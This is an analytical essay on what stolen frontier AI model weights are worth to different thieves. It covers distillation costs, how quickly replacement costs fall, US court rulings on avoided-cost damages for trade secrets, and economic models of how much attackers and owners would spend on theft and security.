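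Distillation would be cheaper. Assuming it cuts the $450 million to a third, the follower would spend $150 million, plus $10 million on the other model's answers and $50 million on reinforcement learning, which those answers can't fully replace. The total is $210 million. Paid access is no use to the follower, because it wants its own model to sell. The theft saves it $210 million, or $450 million if the owner has found a way to stop distillation, so blocking distillation makes the weights more attractive to steal.

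The third thief is a large company with neither chips nor know-how, which wants the model for its own employees. Buying access would cost $5 million a year, or $15 million over three years. Running a stolen copy would cost $4 million a year for rented chips and a few engineers, or $12 million over the same period, so the theft would save the company $3 million.

The result is very different if this buyer is a government agency that the owner refuses to serve and that can't get access through a reseller. It would have to build a laboratory. A new team might skip only a third of the experiments and, because of its mistakes, spend $1.2 billion on the rest, twice as much as the owner did. If its final run took twice as much computing as the owner's, that would add $200 million, and recruiting the team and setting it up might cost another $200 million. The total would be $1.6 billion.

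| Thief | Cheapest other route | Avoided cost | Compared with the owner's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival at the frontier | Further training of its own model | $20 million | A fifth of the final run |
| Follower with chips | Distillation | $210 million | About twice the final run |
| Follower, if the owner stops distillation | Imitation of published methods | $450 million | Just under half of the total |
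| Buyer that can pay for access | Paid access | $3 million | 3% of the final run |
| Buyer that can't get access | A new laboratory | $1.6 billion | 1.6 times the total |

There is reason to doubt the $1.6 billion figure. A new laboratory would need years to produce a frontier model, so an agency that expected a comparable open-weight model within months would wait for it. Savings above the owner's whole budget are probably rare, because they require a thief that is rich and determined, has no other access to the model, and needs an ability that nobody is likely to give away.

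### Do followers really pay less?

How much the follower saves depends heavily on how many experiments it can skip. Skipping only a third of them instead of two-thirds would raise the cost of imitation from $450 million to $750 million.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes two cases in which followers came close to a leader's result. After Google DeepMind unveiled AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar system called RoseTTAFold within seven months. The team knew the general design but not the details, which DeepMind published the same day RoseTTAFold came out. Training took four weeks on 64 GPUs, or 43,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $130,000 at $3 an hour. But RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, so it wasn't a full replacement.

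The other case is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Several laboratories released their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including its base model, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. It also repeats a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If so, a frontier rival that stole o1 at that point would have saved very little. Amodei thought companies could imitate o1 this quickly only because reasoning training was new and still cheap, and he expected that to end as they scaled it up.

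Both cases are better evidence of the cost of training than of the cost of the experiments before it. Denain and Wu's comparison is the main evidence on the experiments. A follower that can skip experiments should use a larger share of its research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai hardly does.

Three companies are too few to settle the matter. MiniMax's high share also depends on a rough guess about its video model, and Z.ai's low share doesn't prove that it did without outside help. Denain and Wu mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, which might be a sign of distillation, although the model could also have learned this from AI-generated text on the web.

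A more basic problem is that the final run's share of research compute doesn't measure how much a follower saves. Suppose a leader spends $900 million on experiments and $100 million on a final run. A follower skips two-thirds of the experiments, and better methods let it match the model with a final run that costs a third as much, so it spends $300 million and $33 million. The final run takes 10% of research compute at both companies, even though the follower spent a third as much in total.

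A better test would compare what different companies spent to reach the same level of performance. The available figures allow only a crude version. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by months. This suggests that following is much cheaper than leading. It doesn't measure how much less a follower spends to match a leading model, because the followers' models were weaker and some of the best Chinese models came from other companies.

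Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Leaders also copy ideas from followers, and even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own. A thief also avoids that delay, and the time saved may be worth more to a competing company than the price of the chips.

### Distillation as a rival price

American companies and officials have described large distillation campaigns in 2026, but have measured them in exchanges and tokens. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It says distillation gives competitors powerful capabilities "at a fraction of the cost" of independent development, but puts no dollar value on what the three companies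 took. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that, in a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges.

Officials have been just as vague about money. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also spoke of "a fraction of the cost" in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The summary of *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI dated 8 September, refers to "reduced financial expenditures" without giving a sum. The NSA's announcement, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, lists compute, electricity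 and foundational research as costs that distillers avoid, but gives no figure.

The NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data, but they don't estimate that cost. Their objection may be sound, but they list Grok 4 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for V3 and R1. Both came out more than six months after the $5.6 million run, so they could only have contributed to later versions.

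The data itself is fairly cheap to buy. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, cites Nathan Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, they would have cost $2.3 million to $6 million. The actual bill may have been lower, since the agencies report that the companies bought subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers.

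That is the price of the answers, which can be far less than the money they save. In the follower's case above, $10 million of answers and $50 million of further training replaced $300 million of other spending. The assumed threefold saving comes from Epoch AI, which tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar performance several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

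The evidence for a threefold saving is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods used, so it saved at most a factor of six. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a smaller model with 32 billion weights, the copy scored 94% on a mathematics test, against R1's 97%. On a harder set of science questions it scored 62%, against 72%. Distillation may therefore be a very cheap alternative to stealing weights for a thief who wants one narrow skill, but it is not one for a thief who wants the model's full range.

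CNAS explains that to get better figures, a researcher would have to train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. The researcher would also need the Chinese companies' own models and data.

Distillation usually breaks the seller's terms of use, but a prediction of what a thief would do should still include it, because a company willing to steal weights would hardly refuse to open false accounts. A judge valuing the weights might exclude it.

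### How fast the cost falls

The price of matching a given model drops as developers find better methods and data. If the compute needed for the same performance halves every eight months, as it did on average from 2012 to 2023, then:

Cost after m months = original cost × ½^(m ÷ 8)

If the compute needed for training halves every eight months, a $100 million run would cost about $35 million to match after a year. At the fourfold yearly fall that Amodei assumed in early 2025, it would cost $25 million. Gundlach and colleagues used the prices of open models to estimate a threefold yearly fall. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists all three estimates, which measure slightly different things. The eight-month figure is for training compute, Amodei's is a guess about the whole cost curve, and Gundlach's is based on what sellers charge.

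Newer estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. This includes post-training, which the older estimates mostly leave out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to measure how quickly the least compute needed to reach each level of performance fell. The median result is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold.

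| Estimate | Yearly fall | Cost to match a $100 million run after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every eight months | 2.8-fold | $35 million | $12.5 million |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3-fold | $33 million | $11 million |
| Amodei | 4-fold | $25 million | $6.3 million |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | $10 million | $1 million |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | $6.3 million | $390,000 |
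| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | $1.7 million | $28,000 |

The last figure is hard to believe. If anyone could match a two-year-old frontier model for $28,000, universities would do it routinely. The 60-fold estimate also comes with a forecast of a slower fall over the next year, perhaps 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 allow a rough check of Amodei's guess. GPT-4's final run cost about $78 million at rental prices, and 21 months later DeepSeek trained V3, a better model, for $5.6 million. The cost therefore fell about 4.4-fold a year, close to his guess. Because V3 is better than GPT-4, the cost of training a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have fallen somewhat faster. If the agencies are right, part of the fall may come from V3's use of data distilled from American models.

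All these rates are averages from small and messy datasets, and the cost of building a model instead of stealing one may fall more slowly. Epoch AI attributes much of the progress to better data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars. A builder who needs a tenth of the computing but has to buy expert-written examples saves less than 90%.

The historical rates also include large improvements that can't happen twice. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. A model stolen today already has both improvements, so the cost of matching it may barely fall for a while, then drop suddenly when someone finds another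 improvement that large. But Epoch AI points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that progress hasn't stalled.

The same study finds that the gains depend on scale. For training runs of 10²³ FLOP, Epoch AI puts the study's estimate at about 2.2-fold a year. For very small runs, the gains may be only 20-fold over ten years, or about 1.35-fold a year. The replacement cost of a small specialist model may therefore fall more slowly than that of a frontier model. However, the researchers ran their experiments at a tiny fraction of frontier scale and extrapolated to larger runs.

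Chip prices can also work against the trend. A 30% rise in chip rental prices, like the one in early 2026, would raise the $35 million to $46 million.

The largest gap in the estimates is that they cover training runs but omit research. If the cost of training halves every eight months, the follower's $150 million final run falls to $53 million after a year. But if the $300 million of experiments doesn't get cheaper, imitation still costs about $350 million, only a fifth less than before. The experiments probably do get cheaper as the owner's methods leak out, but nobody has measured how fast. Combining the highest rates in the table with a separate saving for distillation would also be a mistake, because distilled data may partly explain why those rates are so high.

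### When a free model catches up

If an open-weight model is just as useful as the stolen one, the thief could have replaced the stolen model for almost nothing by downloading the open one and perhaps fine-tuning it. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the gap between Chinese and American models roughly indicates how long the thief would have had to wait for an open-weight equivalent of a frontier American model. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

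The wait for an open model may be somewhat longer than that, because some Chinese companies don't release their best models. Alibaba, for example, publishes most of its models but not the strongest. The gap could also widen. Epoch AI thinks it is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, given export controls and American companies' spending on data centres. Tang Jie, founder and chief scientist of Z.ai, has said that the gap may already be growing.

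Even so, the typical seven-month wait for a free equivalent matters more to many thieves than the exact rate of algorithmic progress. After seven months, matching the $100 million run would still cost $55 million if the cost halves every eight months, or $26 million if it falls tenfold a year. Once a free equivalent appears, both figures drop to nearly zero, and the thief has gained only the earlier use of the model.

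The lag comes from an average over many benchmarks, and a model can catch up on average but still be worse at what a particular thief needs. Amodei made this point about V3, which came close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet on some tasks but, in his view, was far behind it in practical coding. A company that wants to summarise documents may have had a good enough free model before the theft, in which case the stolen weights saved it nothing. An intelligence agency that wants the best available tool for breaking into networks may find no free substitute for years.

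## How do courts price stolen research?

US courts usually value a stolen trade secret by what the owner lost or what the thief gained, and they often measure the gain by the development costs the thief avoided. In the best-known dispute over avoided costs, a jury awarded $285 million, an appeals court overturned the award, and a second jury awarded the owner $70 million for a different kind of loss. Other appeals courts have approved awards that the court in that case would probably have rejected. No US court appears to have valued stolen model weights.

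### What an owner can claim

A trade secret is information that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect and that is valuable because competitors don't have it and can't readily get it by proper means. A closely guarded weights file should fit that definition. Under the main federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a court can order the thief to pay for:

- the owner's actual loss, plus any unjust enrichment (the thief's gain) not already counted in that loss
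- or, instead of both, a reasonable royalty for using the secret
- exemplary damages of up to twice either amount, as a punishment, if the theft was wilful and malicious

The court can also issue an injunction, an order to stop using the secret.

The words "not already counted" prevent double payment. If a rival earns $5 million from sales that would have earned the owner $8 million, the owner gets $8 million, not $13 million. Development costs matter because a thief can also gain by avoiding them.

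### Syntel v. TriZetto

TriZetto makes Facets, software that health insurers use to process claims. In 2010 it hired Syntel, an IT company, to help install and customise Facets for customers, and gave Syntel's staff access to its trade secrets. A 2012 change to the contract let Syntel compete for that work, but not use TriZetto's secrets to do it. The two companies fell out after one of Syntel's competitors bought TriZetto in 2014, and a jury later found that Syntel had misused 104 trade secrets.

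TriZetto's *Appendix* (2023), part of a filing to the Supreme Court, reprints the appeals court's opinion, which gives these figures:

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| TriZetto's total spending on developing Facets | Over $500 million |
| The part its expert counted as Syntel's avoided costs | $285 million |
| TriZetto's lost profits on one contract | $8.5 million |
| Syntel's revenue from that contract | $27 million |
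| Syntel's profit from that contract | $0.8 million |

The $285 million was TriZetto's own spending from 2004 to 2014, minus research that clients had paid for. The trial record doesn't include the expert's reason for choosing that part. Syntel offered no estimate of its own. Its lawyers argued that avoided costs made no sense here because Syntel sold services, not software, and because TriZetto still had Facets and earned hundreds of millions of dollars a year from it.

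In 2020 the jury awarded the full $285 million, plus twice that amount in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive damages to $285 million, for a total of $570 million, and barred Syntel from using the secrets.

In May 2023 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, agreed that Syntel had stolen the secrets but cancelled the $285 million award. TriZetto's secrets were still secret, and Facets was worth more than when the theft occurred. The injunction stopped Syntel from profiting further from whatever costs it had avoided. The court concluded that TriZetto had suffered no harm beyond its lost profits, which already covered Syntel's $0.8 million gain, so a further $285 million would be a windfall.

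The court said avoided costs might be allowed if a thief had used the secret to build a competing product, had destroyed the secret's value, or could not be stopped from profiting in future.

TriZetto still had two smaller awards. New York law doesn't allow avoided costs as damages, so the jury's award under state law was a royalty of $142 million, half of the avoided costs, according to a court opinion reproduced in Finnegan's *Syntel Sterling Best Shores Mauritius Ltd. v. TriZetto Group, Inc*. The jury also awarded $59 million for copyright infringement. The trial judge struck out both awards in 2024, according to Paul, Weiss' *Atos Defeats $201 Million Damages Award on Remand in Trade Secrets Dispute*, an account by Syntel's lawyers.

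At a new trial, TriZetto argued that Syntel had used the secrets to sell itself as a cheaper alternative, forcing TriZetto to lower its prices to keep clients. The second jury awarded nearly $70 million for this in June 2025, and the judge upheld the award in March 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Federal Court Approves Flexible Damages Approach in $70 Million Trade-Secret Verdict* (2026). The award is a quarter of the avoided costs but eight times the lost profits TriZetto's expert first presented, so an owner's "actual loss" depends heavily on which losses it tries to prove.

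### The courts disagree

Each regional appeals court, or circuit, binds only the trial courts in its own area. Before the TriZetto ruling, the Seventh Circuit upheld $140 million in avoided costs against Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian IT company, for stealing secrets from the medical software company Epic. Epic suffered no economic harm, but the secrets gave Tata a significant head start. The Third Circuit upheld $8.8 million against a Chinese glassmaker. Both cases involved state laws with nearly the same wording as the federal one. In TriZetto, the Second Circuit declined to follow either decision.

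In November 2025 the Fifth Circuit also rejected the Second Circuit's test. Tata had used the secrets of Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) to develop its own insurance software, BaNCS, for the US market. CSC's expert estimated Tata's gain at $56.2 million in avoided development costs or $55.5 million in expected profits. The trial judge awarded the higher figure and another $112 million in exemplary damages.

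In *Computer Sciences Corporation v. Tata Consultancy Services Limited*, Judge Higginson (2025) wrote for the court that the federal law does not require an owner to prove a separate, measurable harm before claiming the thief's gain. If a thief avoids $1 million in costs and keeps using the secret, making it pay $1 million only puts it where it would have been without the theft.

But the court agreed with the Second Circuit that a monetary award and an injunction can overlap. A company that had paid to develop BaNCS honestly would own the result, whereas Tata had to pay the development costs and also stop using the software. The court removed the overlap by narrowing the injunction so that Tata could keep the new version of BaNCS, but not CSC's secrets.

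The Supreme Court declined to hear Tata's appeal in June 2026, so the circuits remain split over avoided-cost damages (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Allows Circuit Split to Persist, Leaving Intact Avoided-Cost Damages Theory*, 2026). A month earlier, the Federal Circuit had ruled in Versata v. Ford that trade-secret owners have a statutory right to pursue unjust enrichment (Faegre Drinker, *Federal Circuit Allows Trade-Secret Damages That District Court Rejected*, 2026). That case was about whether past licence fees limited the award, so it doesn't settle when owners can recover avoided costs.

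In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out a $40 million verdict for Comet, a maker of electronic components, against its competitor XP Power, because a jury instruction was faulty. The court covers California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based. In the opinion, which FindLaw publishes, one judge added that an owner should be able to get both avoided costs and a permanent injunction. If paying the avoided costs bought the right to keep using a secret, he argued, a company might rationally steal first and pay only if caught. No other judge joined this part of the opinion, so it isn't binding.

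| Case | Court and year | Avoided costs awarded | Result on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic v. Tata | Seventh Circuit, 2020 | $140 million | Upheld |
| PPG v. Jiangsu Tie Mao Glass | Third Circuit, 2022 | $8.8 million | Upheld |
| Syntel v. TriZetto | Second Circuit, 2023 | $285 million | Cancelled |
| CSC v. Tata | Fifth Circuit, 2025 | $56 million | Upheld, with a narrower injunction |
| Comet v. XP Power | Ninth Circuit, 2026 | $20 million | Cancelled, new trial ordered |

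Lawyers disagree about where the Seventh Circuit now stands. The Ninth Circuit judge counted it among the courts that allow avoided costs alongside an injunction. Faegre Drinker, in its account of the Tata appeal, groups it with the Second Circuit as a court that requires harm to the owner. Law360's *7th Circ. Ruling Muddies Split on Trade Secret Damages* (2024) attributes the confusion to a July 2024 ruling in a dispute between the radio makers Motorola and Hytera.

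### What an expert has to show

The judge in the first TriZetto trial defined avoided costs as what Syntel would have had to spend "to achieve the same result" without the secrets. By that definition, avoided costs are the thief's own cost of doing the work, but experts often start from what the owner spent because the owner has the records.

A court may accept the owner's spending as a measure of what the stolen information was worth, but only the spending on information that was actually secret. Comet's expert added up the costs recorded under the company's internal codes for each project and assumed that all the confidential information in those projects was valuable to XP Power. XP Power replied that anyone could have learned some of it by opening a competitor's product or reading patents. The Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial partly because it couldn't tell how much of the $20 million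 paid for information that was publicly available.

In a case the Fifth Circuit decided in January 2026, the plaintiff, Trinseo, lost a $75 million verdict because its expert had valued ten alleged secrets together and the jury found that the defendants had taken only four. Coleman's *Left with Nothing but an Injunction* treats the case as a warning to divide damages by secret. An AI developer that claimed its whole research budget as damages for the theft of one model would face the same problem.

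None of these rulings gives a separate rule for failed experiments. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, recognises that knowing what doesn't work can be a valuable secret. Under the definition from the TriZetto trial, failures should count if the thief would have had to go through similar ones. An expert who uses the owner's total spending automatically includes the cost of failures, and the defendant then has to argue that it would have avoided some of them.

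The award may also depend on the head start, the time a thief gains over a competitor who gets the information lawfully. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* reports that the Federal Circuit measures the head start by when someone could have reverse-engineered the secret, not by when the defendant did. Profits earned after that point don't come from the theft.

It is less clear that the length of the head start limits an award for avoided costs, because the thief saves that money at once, even if its product never reaches the market. If an equally good free AI model would have appeared seven months later, a profit-based award would cover about seven months of sales, while an award for avoided costs might cover years of research. The defendant would presumably argue that it would have waited for the free model and spent nothing.

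Development cost also differs from value. The Ninth Circuit judge gave the example of Coca-Cola, whose inventor perfected the recipe in a few months, although a huge company now depends on it. In Comet's case, the jury awarded $20 million in avoided costs, while XP Power's expected profits implied that the secrets were worth well over $100 million.

### How criminal courts define the loss

Federal judges consult the US Sentencing Guidelines, which recommend longer sentences for larger losses. For trade secrets, the commentary in the 2024 edition tells judges to consider either the cost of developing the information or how much the crime reduced its value. These two amounts can differ greatly. Facets cost over $500 million to develop, but the appeals court found that the theft hadn't reduced the value of TriZetto's secrets.

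Suppose DeepSeek had kept V3 secret and a first-time offender had stolen the weights. If the court counted the $5.6 million cost of the final run as the loss, the recommended sentence under the 2024 sentencing guidelines would be about four to five years, before other adjustments. If it counted a total development cost of $40 million, the recommended sentence would be six and a half to eight years. A loss seven times as large would lengthen the sentence by only about half because the guidelines group losses into broad bands.

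The law on fines for companies comes closer to measuring value by avoided cost. A court can fine a company up to three times the stolen secret's value to that company, a value that includes the research and design expenses it avoided.

Judges don't have to follow the guidelines, and the loss on record can be small. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who left Google's self-driving car project and later joined Uber, admitted to stealing one document. In his plea agreement, he accepted up to $1.5 million as a reasonable estimate of the loss, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced 18 Months Jail Trade Secret Theft Google*. The judge still called the theft the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen.

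### The AI cases so far

The most prominent criminal case about AI secrets is against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. Prosecutors said 105 of the documents he took were trade secrets about how Google designs its AI chips and connects them into supercomputers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. That information would help someone train models, but it isn't a model.

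A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* said the sentence for theft would probably depend partly on the value of what he took.

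Ding was sentenced to one day short of a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Published reports give no development cost for the documents. The restitution is a poor measure of that cost, because restitution repays a victim's losses and Google still had its technology. The Wire China notes that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed the secrets to anyone, which would also make any loss in value hard to prove.

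In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a departing engineer. The next month it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired away employees to get xAI's secrets. In its complaint against Li, xAI claimed that the material could save competitors billions of dollars in research. This is an avoided-cost argument, but it doesn't value any set of weights, and a company can make such a claim at the start of a lawsuit without calculating the amount.

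### Applying the rules to stolen weights

The choice of court could matter more than the choice between final run cost and total development cost. In the first section's hypothetical case, the theft of a model that cost $500 million to develop saved a rival $120 million and cost the owner $30 million in contracts, treated here as lost profits. A court following the Second Circuit might award only the $30 million if an injunction stopped the rival. A court following the Fifth Circuit could start from $120 million, and exemplary damages could raise the total to $360 million. Neither court would simply reimburse the owner for the $500 million.

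The Fifth Circuit's compromise is hard to apply to weights. Tata could give up CSC's secrets and keep its own software, BaNCS, but for a rival running a stolen model, the secret and the product are the same file. An order to delete that file would take away everything the $120 million was supposed to pay for, so a court might reduce the award to cover only past use. If the rival had trained the stolen weights further or distilled them into a new model, the result would be more like BaNCS, and the court would have to decide whether the rival could keep it.

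Federal trade secret law doesn't treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret, so a rival might argue that distillation was a lawful and cheaper alternative, even if the owner's terms of use prohibited it. A court would have to rule on that argument before it could calculate the avoided costs.

All of this assumes the thief obeys the court. Owners can value an injunction highly. IPWatchdog's *Trade Secret Misappropriation* (2025) describes a medical device company whose $452 million jury award fell to $59.4 million in exchange for a permanent injunction. But if a thief posts the weights on the internet, no court order can make them secret again. The Second Circuit suggested that avoided costs might be appropriate when a theft destroys a secret in this way.

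A thief abroad may ignore a US court's order. US courts can award damages for sales in other countries, as IP Update's *Message Received* (2024) explains in its account of Motorola's case against Hytera, a Chinese company. But the money can be hard to collect. In August 2025 a judge held Hytera in contempt and ordered it to pay $59.3 million in unpaid royalties plus $11.2 million in interest, according to the U.S. District Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). Hytera at least took part in the case, which a foreign intelligence agency probably wouldn't do.

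The US government can act where courts have little power. In October 2026 it imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to Ding, including a company he founded. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the sanctions prohibit Americans from investing in these entities or buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The sanctions may make it harder for the entities to raise money, but they don't require anyone to delete files or compensate Google.

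The Second Circuit refused to award avoided costs partly because an injunction had already stopped Syntel from using the trade secrets. That reason doesn't apply to a foreign thief whom an injunction can't stop, so the owner's claim to avoided costs would be stronger. But the owner may collect none of that larger award if the thief has no assets that a US court can reach.

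## Does the choice of measure change how well the weights should be protected?

The choice of measure changes how much protection seems justified if planners put the figure into the usual formulas. Weights worth $5.6 million wouldn't repay the full budget of a standard hacking operation by a leading state, while weights worth $5 billion might repay the most expensive operations that RAND describes. The most an owner should spend on extra security also rises, from about $0.2 million to $184 million if the chance of theft is 10%. But the owner's spending limit should be based on what the owner would lose, which replacement cost doesn't measure, and neither calculation includes harm to the public.

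### What an attacker would pay

An attacker who cares only about money won't spend more on a theft than it can expect to gain:

Most worth spending = chance of success × avoided cost

The amount an attacker could justify spending to steal weights depends on how their value is measured. Earlier sections gave values of $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3's final run, $45 million for the upper end of the estimate of V3's total development cost, and $5 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2024. With a 10% chance of success, an attacker could justify spending up to $560,000, $4.5 million or $500 million, respectively. These limits assume that the thief would otherwise have spent as much as the owner did, although many thieves have a cheaper alternative.

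RAND's report on weights sorts attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same classes. Dividing each budget by the value of the weights gives the chance of success at which a full-budget attack breaks even:

| Class of attack | People and time | Budget, up to | Break-even chance at $5.6 million | At $45 million | At $5 billion |
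|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 | 0.02% | 0.002% | Near zero |
| 2. Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | 0.2% | 0.02% | Near zero |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months | $1 million | 18% | 2.2% | 0.02% |
| 4. Standard operations by leading state groups | 100 people, a year | $10 million | Never pays | 22% | 0.2% |
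| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | Never pays | Never pays | 20% |

On these figures, weights valued at $5.6 million would attract criminals with a good chance of success. At $45 million they would also attract ordinary state operations, and at $5 billion they could attract any class of attacker.

The three values come from two developers of very different sizes, which makes the choice of measure seem to matter more than it does. For GPT-4.5 alone, the narrow figure is about $400 million and the broadest is $5 billion. Either would justify a $10 million operation, which needs a 2.5% chance of success to break even at the lower value and 0.2% at the higher. The choice matters only for a $1 billion operation, which would lose money at the lower value even if it succeeded. A frontier developer should therefore expect attacks from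 capable states whichever measure it uses.

The leading companies may not be ready for skilled government hackers. RAND also defines five security levels, each designed to stop the class of attack with the same number. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), a Financial Times report from December 2026 put both companies at or just below level 3. That is enough to keep out criminal groups but not skilled government hackers. Another account of the same report, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), places both companies below level 3.

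The table probably overstates the cost of state attacks. RAND points out that states build hacking tools once and use them many times, so one more attack costs far less than its full price. If a state could attack for an extra $500,000, trying to steal even a $5.6 million model would be worthwhile at a 9% chance of success. The most capable states can run more than 100 class 4 operations a year, so whether the weights rank among their top hundred or so targets may matter most.

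An attacker can also try more than once. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, model an attacker who chooses how many attempts to make, each with the same cost and the same chance of success. The attacker gives up if:

Chance of success per attempt ≤ 1 − e^(−cost per attempt ÷ gain)

When the gain is much larger than the cost, the threshold on the right-hand side is roughly the cost divided by the gain. Suppose each attempt costs the thief $1 million. To deter a thief who would gain $5.6 million, the owner has to reduce each attempt's chance of success to 16%. For a gain of $45 million the threshold is 2.2%, and for $5 billion it is 0.02%. Ebel and Mitra call the cost of reaching the threshold the "Price of Deterrence".

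### How much the owner would spend

The best-known formula for a security budget comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. They assume that extra spending lowers the chance of a breach, but that each further dollar achieves less:

Net benefit = (chance of theft before − chance of theft after) × loss − extra spending

The owner should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. That point depends on the breach function, the curve that relates the chance of a breach to spending. Gordon and Loeb worked through two families of curves:

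Chance after spending = v ÷ (αz + 1)^β

Chance after spending = v^(αz + 1)

Here v is the chance that an attack succeeds without extra spending, z is the extra spending, and α and β describe how effective that spending is. The chance of an attack stays fixed. For both families, the best budget is always below 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss.

The table below treats each value as the owner's loss and assumes a 10% chance of theft. The last column shows the best budget for one curve from the first family. On this curve, β equals 1 and the first $1 million of extra spending halves the risk.

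| Value of the weights | Expected loss | 37% ceiling | Best budget in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.6 million | $0.56 million | $0.2 million | Nothing |
| $45 million | $4.5 million | $1.7 million | $1.1 million |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $184 million | $21 million |

In this example, the best budget in millions of dollars is the square root of the expected loss in millions, minus one. At the lowest value, the result is negative, so no extra spending is worthwhile. The highest value is 111 times the middle one, but the best budget for it is only 19 times as large, because later millions of spending reduce the risk much less than the first.

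The 37% figure is still in use. Maryland Smith Research (2026), from the business school where Gordon and Loeb developed the model, offers it to executives as a practical budget benchmark.

### When the 37% limit fails

Gordon and Loeb left open whether their limit holds for every reasonable curve. It doesn't, as Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed with a curve on which enough money removes the risk entirely:

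Chance after spending = v × (1 − z ÷ b)^k, or zero once z reaches b

Here b is the price of complete security. As k falls towards 2, the best budget rises towards 50% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assumed that no budget could remove the risk completely, but Willemson shows that a slightly altered curve satisfies that assumption and gives the same result. Relaxing a condition on the curve's smoothness brings the best budget close to 100% of the expected loss. The ceilings for the three values would then be $0.56 million, $4.5 million and $500 million.

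The mathematicians Marc Lelarge and Yuliy Baryshnikov extended the 37% limit to a wide range of curves, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later account of the model. Ebel and Mitra give the condition that the curve must be log-convex, which means that each extra dollar removes at most the same percentage of the remaining risk as the dollar before it.

Weights may not meet that condition. RAND lists 38 ways to steal them and warns that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't protect against the others. If an owner secures its network but leaves its staff open to bribery, a capable attacker will try bribery, so the chance of theft may hardly fall until the owner has dealt with both. Willemson credits the first counterexamples to Kjell Hausken, who used curves on which early spending achieves little. Those curves may describe weights better.

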